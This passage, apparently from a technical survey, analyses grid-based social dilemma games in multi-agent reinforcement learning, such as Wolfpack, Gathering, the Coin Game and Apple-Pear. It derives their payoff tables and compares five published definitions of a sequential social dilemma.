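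Once sharing is the best outcome for the pair, cooperating may require good timing. In Wolfpack, for example, a wolf can cooperate by finding the prey and waiting for its partner before capturing it. The wait is wasted if the partner never comes, which is the risk in a Stag Hunt. Leibo and colleagues varied the bonus for hunting together and the distance within which both wolves are rewarded, and found payoff tables matching those of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

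In Battle of the Colors, a game in *VS-Bench* (2025), a red and a blue player move on a five-by-five grid with a red block and a blue block. If both reach the red block, the red player gets 2 and the blue player gets 1. At the blue block, the rewards are reversed. If they go to different blocks, both get 0. Each player would rather meet at its own colour, but meeting at the other's is still better than not meeting. The conflict is therefore about where to meet, and neither player can gain by exploiting the other.

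For the Apple-Pear model, assuming q > 0, these are the ranges that produce each type of game:

| Parameters | Type of game |
|---|---|
| qv < cd | No dilemma, because the detour costs more than it brings in |
| qv > cd and v < 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| v = 1 and cd = 0 | No dilemma, because defection only transfers reward |
| v = 1 and 0 < cd < q | Prisoner's Dilemma in which the only waste is movement |
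| All contests tied, free movement, v > 0, 0 < f < 1/(1 + v) | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| All contests tied, free movement, v > 0, f > 1/(1 + v) | No dilemma, because visiting both fruits is best for each agent and for the pair |

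## How else can the conflict be built into a two-agent grid?

In Apple-Pear, an agent harms its partner by taking fruit that the partner values more. In other grid games, an agent gains by beating its rival to a goal, closing a route, knocking the rival out of play, hunting alone, or taking a coin, which penalizes the coin's owner. Most of these games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They differ in how much greed and fear each motivate defection, and in what an agent must learn to cooperate or defect well.

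### A race to a shared goal

In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012) describe five grid games they first published in 2008. Two players simultaneously choose to move north, south, east or west or to stand still. In most of the games, each move subtracts 1 from the player's score. Standing still has no penalty, and reaching a goal adds 100. The game ends as soon as either player reaches a goal, so both can earn the 100 only by arriving on the same step. The game also has a 5% chance of ending after every step, which gives both players a reason to hurry.

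The players can't share a cell or pass through each other. If both try to enter the same cell, a coin flip decides which one gets in, and the other stays where it was.

In the game modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players share a goal in the centre, two steps from each of them. Each player also has a private goal at the side, three steps away. If both players go to their private goals, they arrive together and both score. If one goes to the centre instead, that player arrives one step earlier and ends the game before the other can score.

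The rules are simple enough to work out the four payoffs by hand:

- **Both go to the side.** The game lasts until the third step with probability 0.95², so the goal is worth 90.25 on average. The two moves before it cost 1 and 0.95, which leaves R = 88.3.
- **One goes to the centre.** That player's goal is worth 95 on average and takes one earlier move, so T = 94. The other player has made two moves for nothing, so S = −1.95.
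- **Both go to the centre.** They collide on the way. The winner of the coin flip gets 94, while the loser has spent 1 and then stands still. The average is P = 46.5.

These figures treat the final step onto a goal as free, which reproduces the 88.3 and 46.5 that Munoz de Cote and Littman report.

The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but greed is much weaker than fear. Going to the centre gains a player only 5.7 if the other goes to the side, but about 48 if the other also goes to the centre. A player that expects its partner to cooperate therefore gives up very little by cooperating too. In the simple model of Apple-Pear, by contrast, defection gains an agent the same amount whatever its partner does.

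Moving the walls and goals changes the kind of conflict. In the layout named after Chicken, both players prefer the path through the centre. The side path crosses a wall that lets a player through on only half of its attempts. In a layout called "compromise", neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside, so players must make a deliberate move to cooperate, not just show restraint. In a coordination layout, the players must get past each other without colliding.

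The fifth layout gives the players unequal positions. Player A can't reach its nearer goal without B's help, and if A sets off for its farther goal, B can follow and reach its own goal first. Each move in this game carries a penalty of 10. Munoz de Cote and Littman note that a penalty of 1 would also work, but only on a much larger grid.

### Gates and zones

A defector can also harm its rival by making the rival's journey longer. Crandall, Altakrori and Hassan, in *Learning by Demonstration in Repeated Stochastic Games*, use a game in which two players start in opposite corners and try to reach each other's starting position in as few moves as possible. A barrier with four gates, all open at first, separates them. The shortest route goes through gate 1.

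- If only one player tries to enter gate 1, it gets through. Gates 1, 2 and 3 then close, and the other player has to take the long way round through gate 4.
- If both try to enter gate 1 at the same time, gates 1 and 2 close and both have to use gate 3.
- If either player goes through gate 2, 3 or 4, gate 1 closes for the rest of the round.

Trying to enter gate 1 counts as defection, and using any other gate counts as cooperation. A player's payoff is minus the number of moves it makes. With the shortest path through each gate, the payoffs to the player on the left of the table are:

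| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −16 | −32 |
| **Player defects** | −10 | −25 |

Defecting saves a player 6 moves if the other player cooperates and 7 if the other defects, but it raises the pair's total from 32 moves when both cooperate to 42 when one defects and 50 when both do. A player that cooperates while the other defects still reaches its goal, unlike the loser of the race to the centre, but takes twice as long as it would if both cooperated.

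*Just Add Pepper* (Crandall, 2012) requires the players only to enter a gate, not to cross to the far corner. Each player gets 10 points for entering and loses 1 for every move, so journeys of 5, 8, 3 and 9 moves give payoffs of R = 5, P = 2, T = 7 and S = 1. The gates have the same roles as before, but with the nearer finish, greed (T − R = 2) is now twice as large as fear (P − S = 1).

Because the gates close, a single move is enough to identify defection. The closing gates also make the harm somewhat artificial, because nothing about two players using one gate requires the others to close. The game is still more demanding than the choices in its payoff table, since players must also find the shortest path through the gate they choose, which Crandall and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Rounds end after 40 moves, and a player that moves at random is unlikely to get across in time.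 Until both players have learned to find their way, the actual payoffs differ from those in the table, so each player chooses a gate while the payoffs are still changing.

*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid with zones for cooperating and zones for defecting. The agents start in a corner, and an agent that enters a zone has to stay there, so they have little to learn except which zone to enter. Social welfare is highest when both agents cooperate. However, the game has two equilibria, which are pairs of policies from which neither agent can gain by switching alone, and in each one agent defects while the other cooperates.

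This is the pattern of Chicken, with greed but no fear. Each agent would like to be the one that defects, so they have to settle which of them will. Because entering a zone is irreversible, an agent that reaches a defection zone first could in principle make cooperating the other's best option. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, committing early to defection would achieve nothing, since the other agent's best reply would be to defect as well.

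### Removing the rival

In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, every apple is worth 1 to either player, so taking one only moves reward from one player to the other. The dilemma comes from a beam that players can fire straight ahead. A player hit twice is out of play for a set number of frames. Hitting a rival brings no reward in itself, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself until the rival returns.

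Designers can adjust the conflict by changing how long a collected apple takes to reappear and how long a removed player stays out of play. Leibo and colleagues found that agents learned to fire more often when apples reappeared slowly or removal lasted a long time. When apples were very plentiful, agents didn't learn to attack, because they couldn't have collected the extra apples anyway.

A simple calculation, which doesn't come from Leibo and colleagues, illustrates why scarcity matters. Suppose a player can collect at most 20 apples in 100 steps, two players share the supply equally, and an attack keeps the rival out for all 100 steps. The calculation leaves out the time spent aiming.

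| Apples that grow in 100 steps | Each player's apples in peace | Attacker's apples | Attacker's gain | Rival's loss | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

An attack both benefits the attacker and leaves apples uncollected only when the supply is between 20 and 40 apples. With 20, attacking is tempting but wastes nothing, because one player can collect them all. With 40, an attack would waste half the supply, but the attacker would gain nothing. Aiming and dodging extend the dilemma to scarcer supplies, because two players that fight lose time they could have spent gathering.

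The beam also explains the fear in Gathering. Two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time, because it doesn't fire back. A player therefore does better when both are aggressive than when it alone is peaceful (P > S).

A version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) sets both times to 25 steps, on a 38-by-16 grid with about 120 places where apples grow. If agents collected every apple as soon as it appeared, the map would supply almost five apples a step. An agent can enter only one cell per step, so two agents could never use up the supply and would have little reason to fight. The same times can produce a conflict on a smaller map or with many agents.

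Aiming the beam is the difficult skill in Gathering, because an attacker has to turn towards a moving rival and hit it twice. The direction the attacker faces matters because it can see 15 squares ahead but only 10 from side to side. Leibo and colleagues add that very efficient cooperation also takes some coordination, because when two players head for the same apple, one of them wastes a trip.

Some games combine removal with other kinds of harm. In the Harvest game used in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), how fast apples grow back depends on how many other apples are nearby, and none grow back once agents have taken them all. Agents can also tag each other, which stops the tagged agent from acting for 25 steps. A selfish agent can therefore attack its rival, take all the apples, or do both. You can't tell from a low total reward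 which of these the agents have learned.

### A bonus for hunting together

In Wolfpack, a player defects by failing to include the other player in a capture. Two wolves chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) gets a reward. Each wolf gets a larger reward when both are within the radius than it would for a lone capture. In the game's story, scavengers may steal a carcass from a lone wolf, but two wolves can guard it.

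If hunting together took no longer than hunting alone, a selfish wolf with a reliable partner would always prefer it. The temptation to hunt alone comes from the time it takes to meet up. Suppose, as another illustration, that a lone wolf needs 10 steps to catch the prey and gets 1 for it, while two wolves that wait for each other need 20 steps. Over 100 steps, a lone hunter makes ten captures and a partner who waits for it gets nothing. If both hunt alone, they make five captures each. If they hunt together, they make five joint captures, and the result depends on how much each wolf gets for one:

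| Reward to each wolf for a joint capture | R | T | S | P | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | No dilemma, because cooperation brings no gain |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Stag Hunt |

A moderate bonus makes cooperation worthwhile for the pair but leaves each wolf tempted to hunt alone. A large bonus removes the greed but not the fear of being exploited. The example leaves out captures in which a lone hunter's partner happens to be close enough to share the reward. These become more frequent as the capture radius grows, and they raise the payoff for being exploited.

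The wolves in Leibo and colleagues' experiments learned two ways to cooperate. They either waited beside the prey for a partner or found each other first and then hunted as a pair. Either way, a wolf has to take its partner's position into account, while a lone hunter only has to follow the prey.

### A fine for taking the other's coin

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a game that looks much more like Apple-Pear. The paper calls it Coins, and later papers often call it the Coin Game. Two players move up, down, left or right on a five-by-five board. Each player and each coin has a colour. A player gets 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

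When the board is empty, a coin of random colour appears in a random place with probability 0.1 on each step. Games end at random and last 500 steps on average during training. The pair does best if each player collects only coins of its own colour, but a selfish player has no reason to leave the other coins alone, because the other player receives the penalty.

To work out the payoffs, assume that exactly one coin is collected on every step, that each colour is equally likely, and that two players who compete for a coin each win it half the time. A cooperator never goes for the other player's coins. The average payoffs per step are then:

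- **Both cooperate.** Half of the coins are a player's own colour, and it collects all of those. R = ½ × 1 = 0.5.
- **A defector meets a cooperator.** The defector collects all the coins of its own colour and half of the other player's, so T = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.75.
- **A cooperator meets a defector.** The cooperator collects half of the coins of its own colour and gets a fine for the other half, so S = ½ × (½ × 1 − ½ × 2) = −0.25.
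- **Both defect.** Each player wins half of all coins, which brings in 0.5. On a quarter of the steps it loses a coin of its own colour and gets a fine of 2, which costs 0.5. P = 0.

These payoffs satisfy all the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, coins appear much less often than once per step, which lowers all four payoffs by the same factor, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

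Altmann and colleagues give different payoffs for their two-player version of the game. They also assume one coin per step and get R = 0.5 and P = 0, but their T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 are twice the values above. To calculate T, they add the defector's average reward from a coin of its own colour (1) to its average reward from a coin of the other colour (0.5). That sum is the reward from two coins, but only one appears per step, so each amount should count for half. Their S should also be halved, because it is the cooperator's average reward when the coin is its own colour, which happens on only half of the steps.

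A player that collects at most one coin per step can't average more than 1, which confirms that 1.5 is too high. The error doesn't change the order T > R > P > S that Altmann and colleagues check, but it does affect the condition that steady cooperation must be better than taking turns at exploitation (2R > T + S). This condition fails with their figures, because the two sides are equal, but holds with the corrected ones, where 2R is 1 and T + S is 0.5.

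Like the simple model of Apple-Pear, this is a donation game, because defecting gains a player 0.25 whatever the other does. A cooperator gives up 0.25 and its partner gains 0.75, a ratio of one third, compared with one half in Apple-Pear. The ratio is one third because the taker of a single coin gains 1, while the owner loses 3 (the 1 it would have earned and a fine of 2).

Changing the fine shows how much of the dilemma depends on it:

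| Fine | R | T | S | P | Cost to cooperator as a share of partner's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 33% |

Without the fine, two defectors do as well as two cooperators, and there is no dilemma. A fine of 1 gives the same ratio as Apple-Pear. Since the fine doesn't change R or T, a larger one makes mutual defection worse for both players without increasing the temptation to exploit a cooperator.

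Lerer and Peysakhovich also applied the same rewards to the video game Pong, where a player gets 1 for scoring and its opponent loses 2. The combined reward is therefore highest when neither player scores, and agents trained on the sum of rewards learned to hit the ball gently back and forth.

### How versions of the Coin Game differ

Researchers still use the Coin Game widely, but often with different rules. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps the five-by-five board, the single coin and the penalty of 2. It pairs agents at random from a population of ten, and its episodes last 50 steps. In Altmann and colleagues' version, episodes last 150 steps, and a new coin appears as soon as an agent collects the old one.

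*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-by-three board whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other. Any cell is at most two moves from any other, compared with up to eight on a five-by-five board without wraparound. The board always has one red and one blue coin, and agents can move or stay put. Episodes last 16 steps, and only the first 15 can bring rewards.

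With a single coin on the board, a player has nothing else to collect when that coin belongs to the other player, so defecting by going after it doesn't mean giving up reward elsewhere. With two coins, a coin of the player's own colour is always available, and going after the other player's coin first can delay collecting it. Cooperation is also easier to sustain, because a cooperator always has a coin to collect.

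On such a small board, both agents will often reach a coin together. Lee and colleagues give each agent 1 and fine the coin's owner 2, which leaves the owner with −1. A coin flip would instead give the owner an average of −0.5 and the other agent 0.5. If every contested coin ends in a tie, Lee and colleagues' rule changes the payoffs per coin to R = 0.5, T = 1, S = −0.5 and P = 0. A defector then gains 1 by joining its partner at the partner's coin, and the partner loses 2. The ratio of cost to benefit rises from one third to one half, although the reward and the fine are the same.

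Altmann and colleagues settle such ties by putting the agents' actions in random order. But the average payoffs they give for a tie, 1 for the other agent and −1 for the coin's owner, match a game where both agents collect the coin. If only the first agent to act gets it, the averages are half as large.

Some versions treat the two players differently. In one variant in *Fairness over Equality*, one agent gets higher rewards than the other. Its penalty is 3 when the low-reward agent takes its coin, while the low-reward agent's penalty is only 1 when the high-reward agent takes its coin. In another variant, one agent has an extra motive to defect because, after it takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps.

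*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a reward scheme without the fine. The paper adapts a coin game from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments, with 256-step episodes and a coin regrowth rate of 0.005. When one player collects a coin under this scheme, the other gets no reward or penalty. The players still affect each other, because a collected coin is gone until another grows. One goal the paper sets is for each player to collect its own colour before the other's, which restricts the order but doesn't ban taking the other player's coins. Results from this version can't be compared directly with those from games that have the fine.

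### What each design isolates

The games' reward scales range from fractions of a coin to goals worth 100. To make the games comparable, the table divides greed and fear by R − P, the amount each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. It includes the games whose payoffs follow from fixed rules or from the simple models. It omits Gathering and Wolfpack because their payoffs depend heavily on the settings.

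| Game | Greed, (T − R) / (R − P) | Fear, (P − S) / (R − P) |
|---|---|---|
| Race to a shared goal | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Crossing to the far corner through a gate | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Entering a gate | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Coin Game, fine of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Apple-Pear | 1 | 1 |

By this measure Apple-Pear has the strongest greed, because an agent gains as much from exploiting a cooperator as from mutual cooperation. The race has almost no greed, so it mainly tests whether players can trust each other. An agent that cooperates in the race might well defect in Apple-Pear, even though both are Prisoner's Dilemmas.

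The designs also call for different skills:

| Design | What it isolates | What agents have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Race to a shared goal | The advantage of arriving first | A short walk, and which goal to choose |
| Closing gates | Harm through a longer route | Finding a path before and after gates close |
| Zones | Which agent gets to defect | Predicting the other agent's choice |
| Gathering | The value of being alone with a resource | Aiming, in order to defect |
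| Wolfpack | The gain from acting together | Meeting up, in order to cooperate |
| Coin Game | Harm that the taker doesn't feel | Telling the colours apart, in order to cooperate |
| Apple-Pear | A mismatch between who takes a fruit and who values it | Telling the fruits apart, in order to cooperate |

The Coin Game and Apple-Pear require nearly the same skills, but they differ in when taking an item does harm. In the Coin Game, a blue player that takes a red coin always lowers the total reward by 1, because the fine applies even if the red player was too far away to collect the coin. Apple-Pear has no fine, beam, closing gate or joint bonus, so the harm depends entirely on what the partner would otherwise have done. If the red agent would never have reached a pear, the blue agent's taking it raises the total by 0.5, before movement costs.

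## When does a grid game count as a social dilemma?

The rules of a grid game don't directly specify the payoffs R, P, S and T, so a definition of a social dilemma has to specify which policies produce them, where play starts, and which inequalities they must satisfy. Researchers have made these choices differently, and the same game can be a social dilemma under one definition but not another.

### Five definitions

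Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two sets of policies that have no members in common. Policies in one set count as cooperation and policies in the other as defection. Take a policy C from the first set and a policy D from the second, and write V<sub>1</sub>(C, D) for agent 1's discounted payoff from a state s when agent 1 follows C and agent 2 follows D. The four payoffs are then:

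R(s) = V<sub>1</sub>(C, C) = V<sub>2</sub>(C, C)

P(s) = V<sub>1</sub>(D, D) = V<sub>2</sub>(D, D)

S(s) = V<sub>1</sub>(C, D) = V<sub>2</sub>(D, C)

T(s) = V<sub>1</sub>(D, C) = V<sub>2</sub>(C, D)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if it has at least one state from which these payoffs satisfy the inequalities for a payoff table, with greed, fear or both. From such a state, choosing between the two policies is like choosing between the two moves in a social dilemma. The inequality R > S follows from the others. If T > R (greed), then 2R > T + S can hold only if R > S. If P > S (fear), then R > S because R > P.

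Wang and colleagues keep the equations and the single qualifying state, but replace the two sets with one set of policies that differ in how cooperative they are, so C only has to be more cooperative than D. They also require both greed and fear, so their definition covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Lerer and Peysakhovich call a pair of policies cooperative from a state if it maximises the sum of the two players' payoffs from that state. This definition uses neither labels nor a payoff table. They define a social dilemma as a game in which no cooperative policies form an equilibrium. If one player commits to cooperating, the other can earn more by exploiting that player. Two players may still reach the cooperative payoffs by threatening to stop cooperating after any defection, but their policies don't count as cooperative because the players wouldn't cooperate in every state.

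A fourth definition, by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, covers any number of players. It uses a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which plots what one more player would get by cooperating and by defecting against the number of others who cooperate. With two players, each curve has only two points:

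| Other players who cooperate | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | P |
| 1 | R | T |

Hughes and colleagues require mutual cooperation to give a higher payoff than mutual defection or being exploited by defectors. Defecting must also give a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. One condition as written refers to a cooperator's payoff in a group with no cooperators, but their diagram makes the intended comparisons clear. For two players, the conditions are R > P, R > S, and at least one of P > S (fear) and T > R (greed), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating with a defector, and T for defecting against a cooperator.

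Hughes and colleagues' definition is looser than Leibo and colleagues' because it omits the condition 2R > T + S, although Hughes and colleagues describe the two as consistent. For example, the exchange of caps with T raised to 7 meets only the looser definition. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning, still uses the looser definition.

Willis and colleagues go back to two separate sets of policies but state their conditions for each agent, using its expected reward over an episode:

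1. The total reward is higher if the agent cooperates than if it defects, whichever policies the others follow.
2. For at least one combination of the others' policies, the agent itself gets more by defecting.
3. The agent gets more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

If the two agents have the same payoffs, the first condition becomes 2R > T + S > 2P. The second inequality, T + S > 2P, is new and requires cooperating to raise the pair's total payoff even when the other agent defects.

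### The same games under each definition

The simple model of Apple-Pear has R = 1, T = 1.25, S = 0.5 and P = 0.75, and passes all five tests. It has both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). Two cooperators get the highest total (2R = 2), followed by a cooperator and a defector (T + S = 1.75), then two defectors (2P = 1.5).

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) implements Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid containing two agents, one stag and two plants. Agents that reach the stag together get 25 each. An agent that reaches it alone gets −1 because the stag mauls it. An agent that reaches a plant gets 2. The episode ends once both agents have received a reward. If cooperators always hunt and defectors always forage, R = 25, T = P = 2 and S = −1.

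The two-by-two board from the discussion of Apple-Pear's preferences is a Chicken game when the less-liked fruit is worth 0.4, which gives R = 1, T = 1.2, S = 0.5 and P = 0.4. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes another grid version of Chicken, in which agents on an eight-by-eight map can clear six snowdrifts. Each cleared drift gives every agent a reward of 6, but the agent that clears it loses 4.

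Kong and colleagues' agents play the snowdrift game in groups of four. If we reduce the group to two and ignore any loss from delay, two cooperators clear three drifts each, so R = 36 − 12 = 24. A lone cooperator clears all six and gets S = 36 − 24 = 12, while its partner gets T = 36. If nobody clears any, P = 0.

| Game | Leibo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Lerer and Peysakhovich | Hughes and colleagues | Willis and colleagues |
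|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-Pear, simple model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stag Hunt with plants | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chicken with fruit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken with snowdrifts | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Stag Hunt fails Wang and colleagues' test because it has no greed. It fails Lerer and Peysakhovich's because hunting together maximises the players' total reward and is also an equilibrium. A player who abandons the hunt while their partner continues gets 2 instead of 25.

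This Stag Hunt fails Willis and colleagues' first condition for a different reason. When one agent forages, the other lowers their total reward from 4 to 1 by hunting instead of foraging. The payoffs Yasir and colleagues measured with trained policies have the same pattern. In one version of the game, two foragers collected 3.82 between them, while a hunter and a forager collected 2.34 or 2.54, depending on which agent hunted. Some Stag Hunts pass this condition. In Leibo and colleagues' table, T + S is 3 and 2P is 2, so a lone hunter raises the total.

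The disagreement over Stag Hunt is about whether fear alone makes a game a social dilemma. Suppose two agents get 2 each for meeting at a fountain, 1 each for meeting at a gate, and nothing if they miss each other. Their rewards are always identical, so their interests can't conflict. But if going to the fountain counts as cooperation, then R = 2, P = 1 and S = T = 0, and the game passes both Leibo and colleagues' test and Hughes and colleagues' test because P > S.

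One argument for the broader definitions is that fear can keep self-interested agents from an outcome they all prefer. Yasir and colleagues' results may be weak evidence for this. In three of the eight versions of their game, agents trained on their own rewards settled on foraging and earned about 4 between them, when hunting together would have earned 50. But a single learner that controlled both agents and was trained to maximise their combined reward did about as badly in those versions. That learner had no partner to distrust, so much of the failure may be due to the difficulty of learning to catch a randomly moving stag. A game meant to test whether agents will give up an advantage for their partner's sake also needs greed.

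The two Chicken games differ in whether one defector lowers the total reward. In the fruit game, one defector lowers it from 2 to 1.7. In the snowdrift game, the total is 48 whether the agents share the work or one does it all, so 2R equals T + S and the strict inequality 2R > T + S fails. Letting one agent do all the clearing is also an equilibrium. The worker gains 2 from each drift it clears, so it has no reason to stop, and its partner benefits without clearing any.

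Lerer and Peysakhovich's method for maintaining cooperation assumes that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that a policy from one cooperative pair works with a partner's policy from another. The snowdrift game breaks this assumption. The total is maximised if blue clears the snow while red waits, or if red clears it while blue waits, but if each agent follows the plan in which it waits, neither clears the snow. Lerer and Peysakhovich treat this as a coordination problem in addition to the cooperation problem.

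A small change to the snowdrift game, discounting later rewards, reverses the results of three tests. Two agents who both work finish sooner and so earn slightly more in total than one working alone, which makes 2R greater than T + S. Each agent would still rather leave a drift to its partner, because that saves it 4 and causes only a short delay. The game then passes every test except Wang and colleagues', which it still fails because it does not meet the fear condition.

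Whether Apple-Pear counts as a social dilemma under Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition depends on their requirement that policies cooperate in every state. In the three-by-three position used earlier, suppose the red agent heads for the pear but turns back for the apple if the blue agent takes the pear first. After blue takes the pear, both agents are two moves from the apple, so they reach it together and share it. Blue gets 0.5 for the pear and 0.5 for half the apple, minus 0.03 for movement, which totals 0.97, the same as it would have got by cooperating.

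Without discounting or a way to wait, two agents that retaliate like this get the cooperative payoffs, and neither can gain by switching policies. Their policies still don't count as cooperative, because sharing the apple gives a lower total reward than leaving it to blue. If retaliatory policies counted as cooperative, this position would not be a dilemma.

Such a threat works in Apple-Pear because the missing pear shows what has happened. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that the Coin Game's board doesn't show who took earlier coins, so an agent without memory can't reward its partner's cooperation or punish its defection.

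### Unequal players

Leibo and colleagues' definition, which Wang and colleagues adopt, uses the same R, P, S and T for both agents. This is reasonable if the position is the same for both. In the three-by-three example, rotating the board 180 degrees and swapping the colours and the fruits leaves the position unchanged. In most positions, though, one agent has an advantage.

Suppose six cells in a row contain, from left to right, the apple, the blue agent, the pear, two empty cells and the red agent. Blue is one step from each fruit, while red is three steps from the pear and five from the apple. If blue defects, it takes the pear and then the apple before red can reach either. Red can never win the apple, whichever policy it follows. Without movement costs, the payoffs are:

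| | R | T | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue agent** | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Red agent** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two agents' payoffs match only for R, so the equations can't give a single value for T, S or P. The game also isn't a dilemma for both agents, because blue does better when both defect than when both cooperate, and red gains nothing by defecting.

Suppose that half the episodes start from this position and half from its mirror image, in which red is next to both fruits. Each agent's average payoffs are then R = 1, T = 1.25, S = 0.5 and P = 0.75, the same as in the simple model of Apple-Pear. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma on average, although neither starting position is one by itself.

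Leibo and colleagues' definition can accommodate this if the random choice of position is part of the game. The game then starts in an extra state, before the agents and the fruit are randomly placed, and both agents have the same expected payoffs from that state. But this works only if each position and its mirror image are equally likely and both agents follow equivalent policies.

Agents that learn separately may not earn the same reward in the same role. In a version of Yasir and colleagues' game where the agents start in opposite top corners and the stag starts in the centre, a cooperator facing a defector averaged 0.49 as player 1 and 0.24 as player 2. The starting positions are mirror images, so the gap probably comes from differences between the trained policies.

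Willis and colleagues' definition avoids the problem because it doesn't require one agent's payoff to equal the other's. The first condition compares total rewards, and the second and third compare an agent's rewards only with what the same agent would get otherwise. Since the definition uses rewards from whole episodes, it can also average over starting positions.

If every episode starts in the row of six cells, the game fails the test because blue fails the third condition and red fails the second. If episodes start equally often in the row and in its mirror image, both agents pass all three conditions. Both results are sensible, since only blue can exploit its partner in the first case, while each agent has something to gain and something to lose in the second.

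The other two definitions work less well for this row. Under Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition it is a dilemma, since blue can gain by taking the pear from a cooperative partner. But red cannot punish blue for defecting, and Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a dilemma can be solved only if there are strategies that leave both players worse off. Hughes and colleagues average payoffs separately over cooperators and over defectors. If each agent takes each role equally often, their diagram for the row is that of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it does not show that blue prefers mutual defection.

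*Fairness over Equality* also gives each agent its own four payoffs and keeps Leibo and colleagues' rule that one qualifying state is enough. It requires the agents to share a motive, either greed or fear, whereas Willis and colleagues allow the agents' motives to differ.

For example, suppose the blue agent has Leibo and colleagues' payoffs for Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0) and the red agent has their payoffs for Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, S = 0, P = 1). Blue's only motive to defect is greed, and red's is fear. The total payoff is 7 if both cooperate, 4 if one defects and 1 if both do. The game passes Willis and colleagues' test but fails the one in *Fairness over Equality*, even though blue's greed gives red good reason to fear defection.

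Willis and colleagues' definition has its own drawback because it adds the agents' rewards together. If the blue agent's rewards in Apple-Pear triple, as in the earlier example, blue raises the total by taking the pear. The game then fails their first condition, although the tripling changes neither agent's incentives. The game still passes the test in *Fairness over Equality*, which doesn't compare one agent's rewards with the other's. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026), among others, avoids the issue by considering only symmetric games.

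### A single qualifying state

Leibo et al. and Wang et al. require only that a suitable state exists, even if it isn't a starting position and agents rarely reach it. Suppose 1% of Apple-Pear episodes start from the three-by-three position and the rest start from the same position with the fruits swapped, so that each agent is next to its favourite. The game still qualifies, just as it would if every episode started from the three-by-three position.

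One reply is to use average payoffs from the start of an episode. Leibo and colleagues do this in their experiments, so the test they apply in practice is stricter than their definition requires. But averaging doesn't exclude rare conflicts. In the example with free movement, T − R and P − S are both 0.005 on average, and all the inequalities still hold.

Reporting the size of these differences helps more. A gain of 0.005 is half of Apple-Pear's penalty for a single step, so it might never affect what an agent learns. The self-interest level wouldn't reveal this problem because it depends on the ratio of one agent's gain to the other's loss, which stays the same however rare the conflict is.

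Averages can also hide a real conflict. Suppose the defecting policy takes two unnecessary steps in each harmless episode, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. These detours lower its average reward by about 0.02 per episode, more than the 0.005 gained from the rare conflict, so defection no longer increases reward on average. An agent that defected only in the rare conflict episodes would still gain by it. Researchers who want to know where a conflict arises therefore need payoffs for individual starting positions as well as the average.

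### Which policies get the labels

Four of the five definitions compare policies that researchers have already classed as more or less cooperative. Leibo and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam in Gathering, and setting two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. The definition doesn't specify where the thresholds should be, or whether the inequalities must hold for every pairing of a cooperative policy with a defecting one.

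The choice can change the verdict even when the rules of the game stay the same. In the three-by-three position, the original cooperative policy never retaliates. If the retaliating policy described above takes its place, the payoffs change as follows:

| Cooperative policy | R | T | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retaliates | 0.97 | 1.47 | −0.03 | 0.49 |
| Retaliates | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

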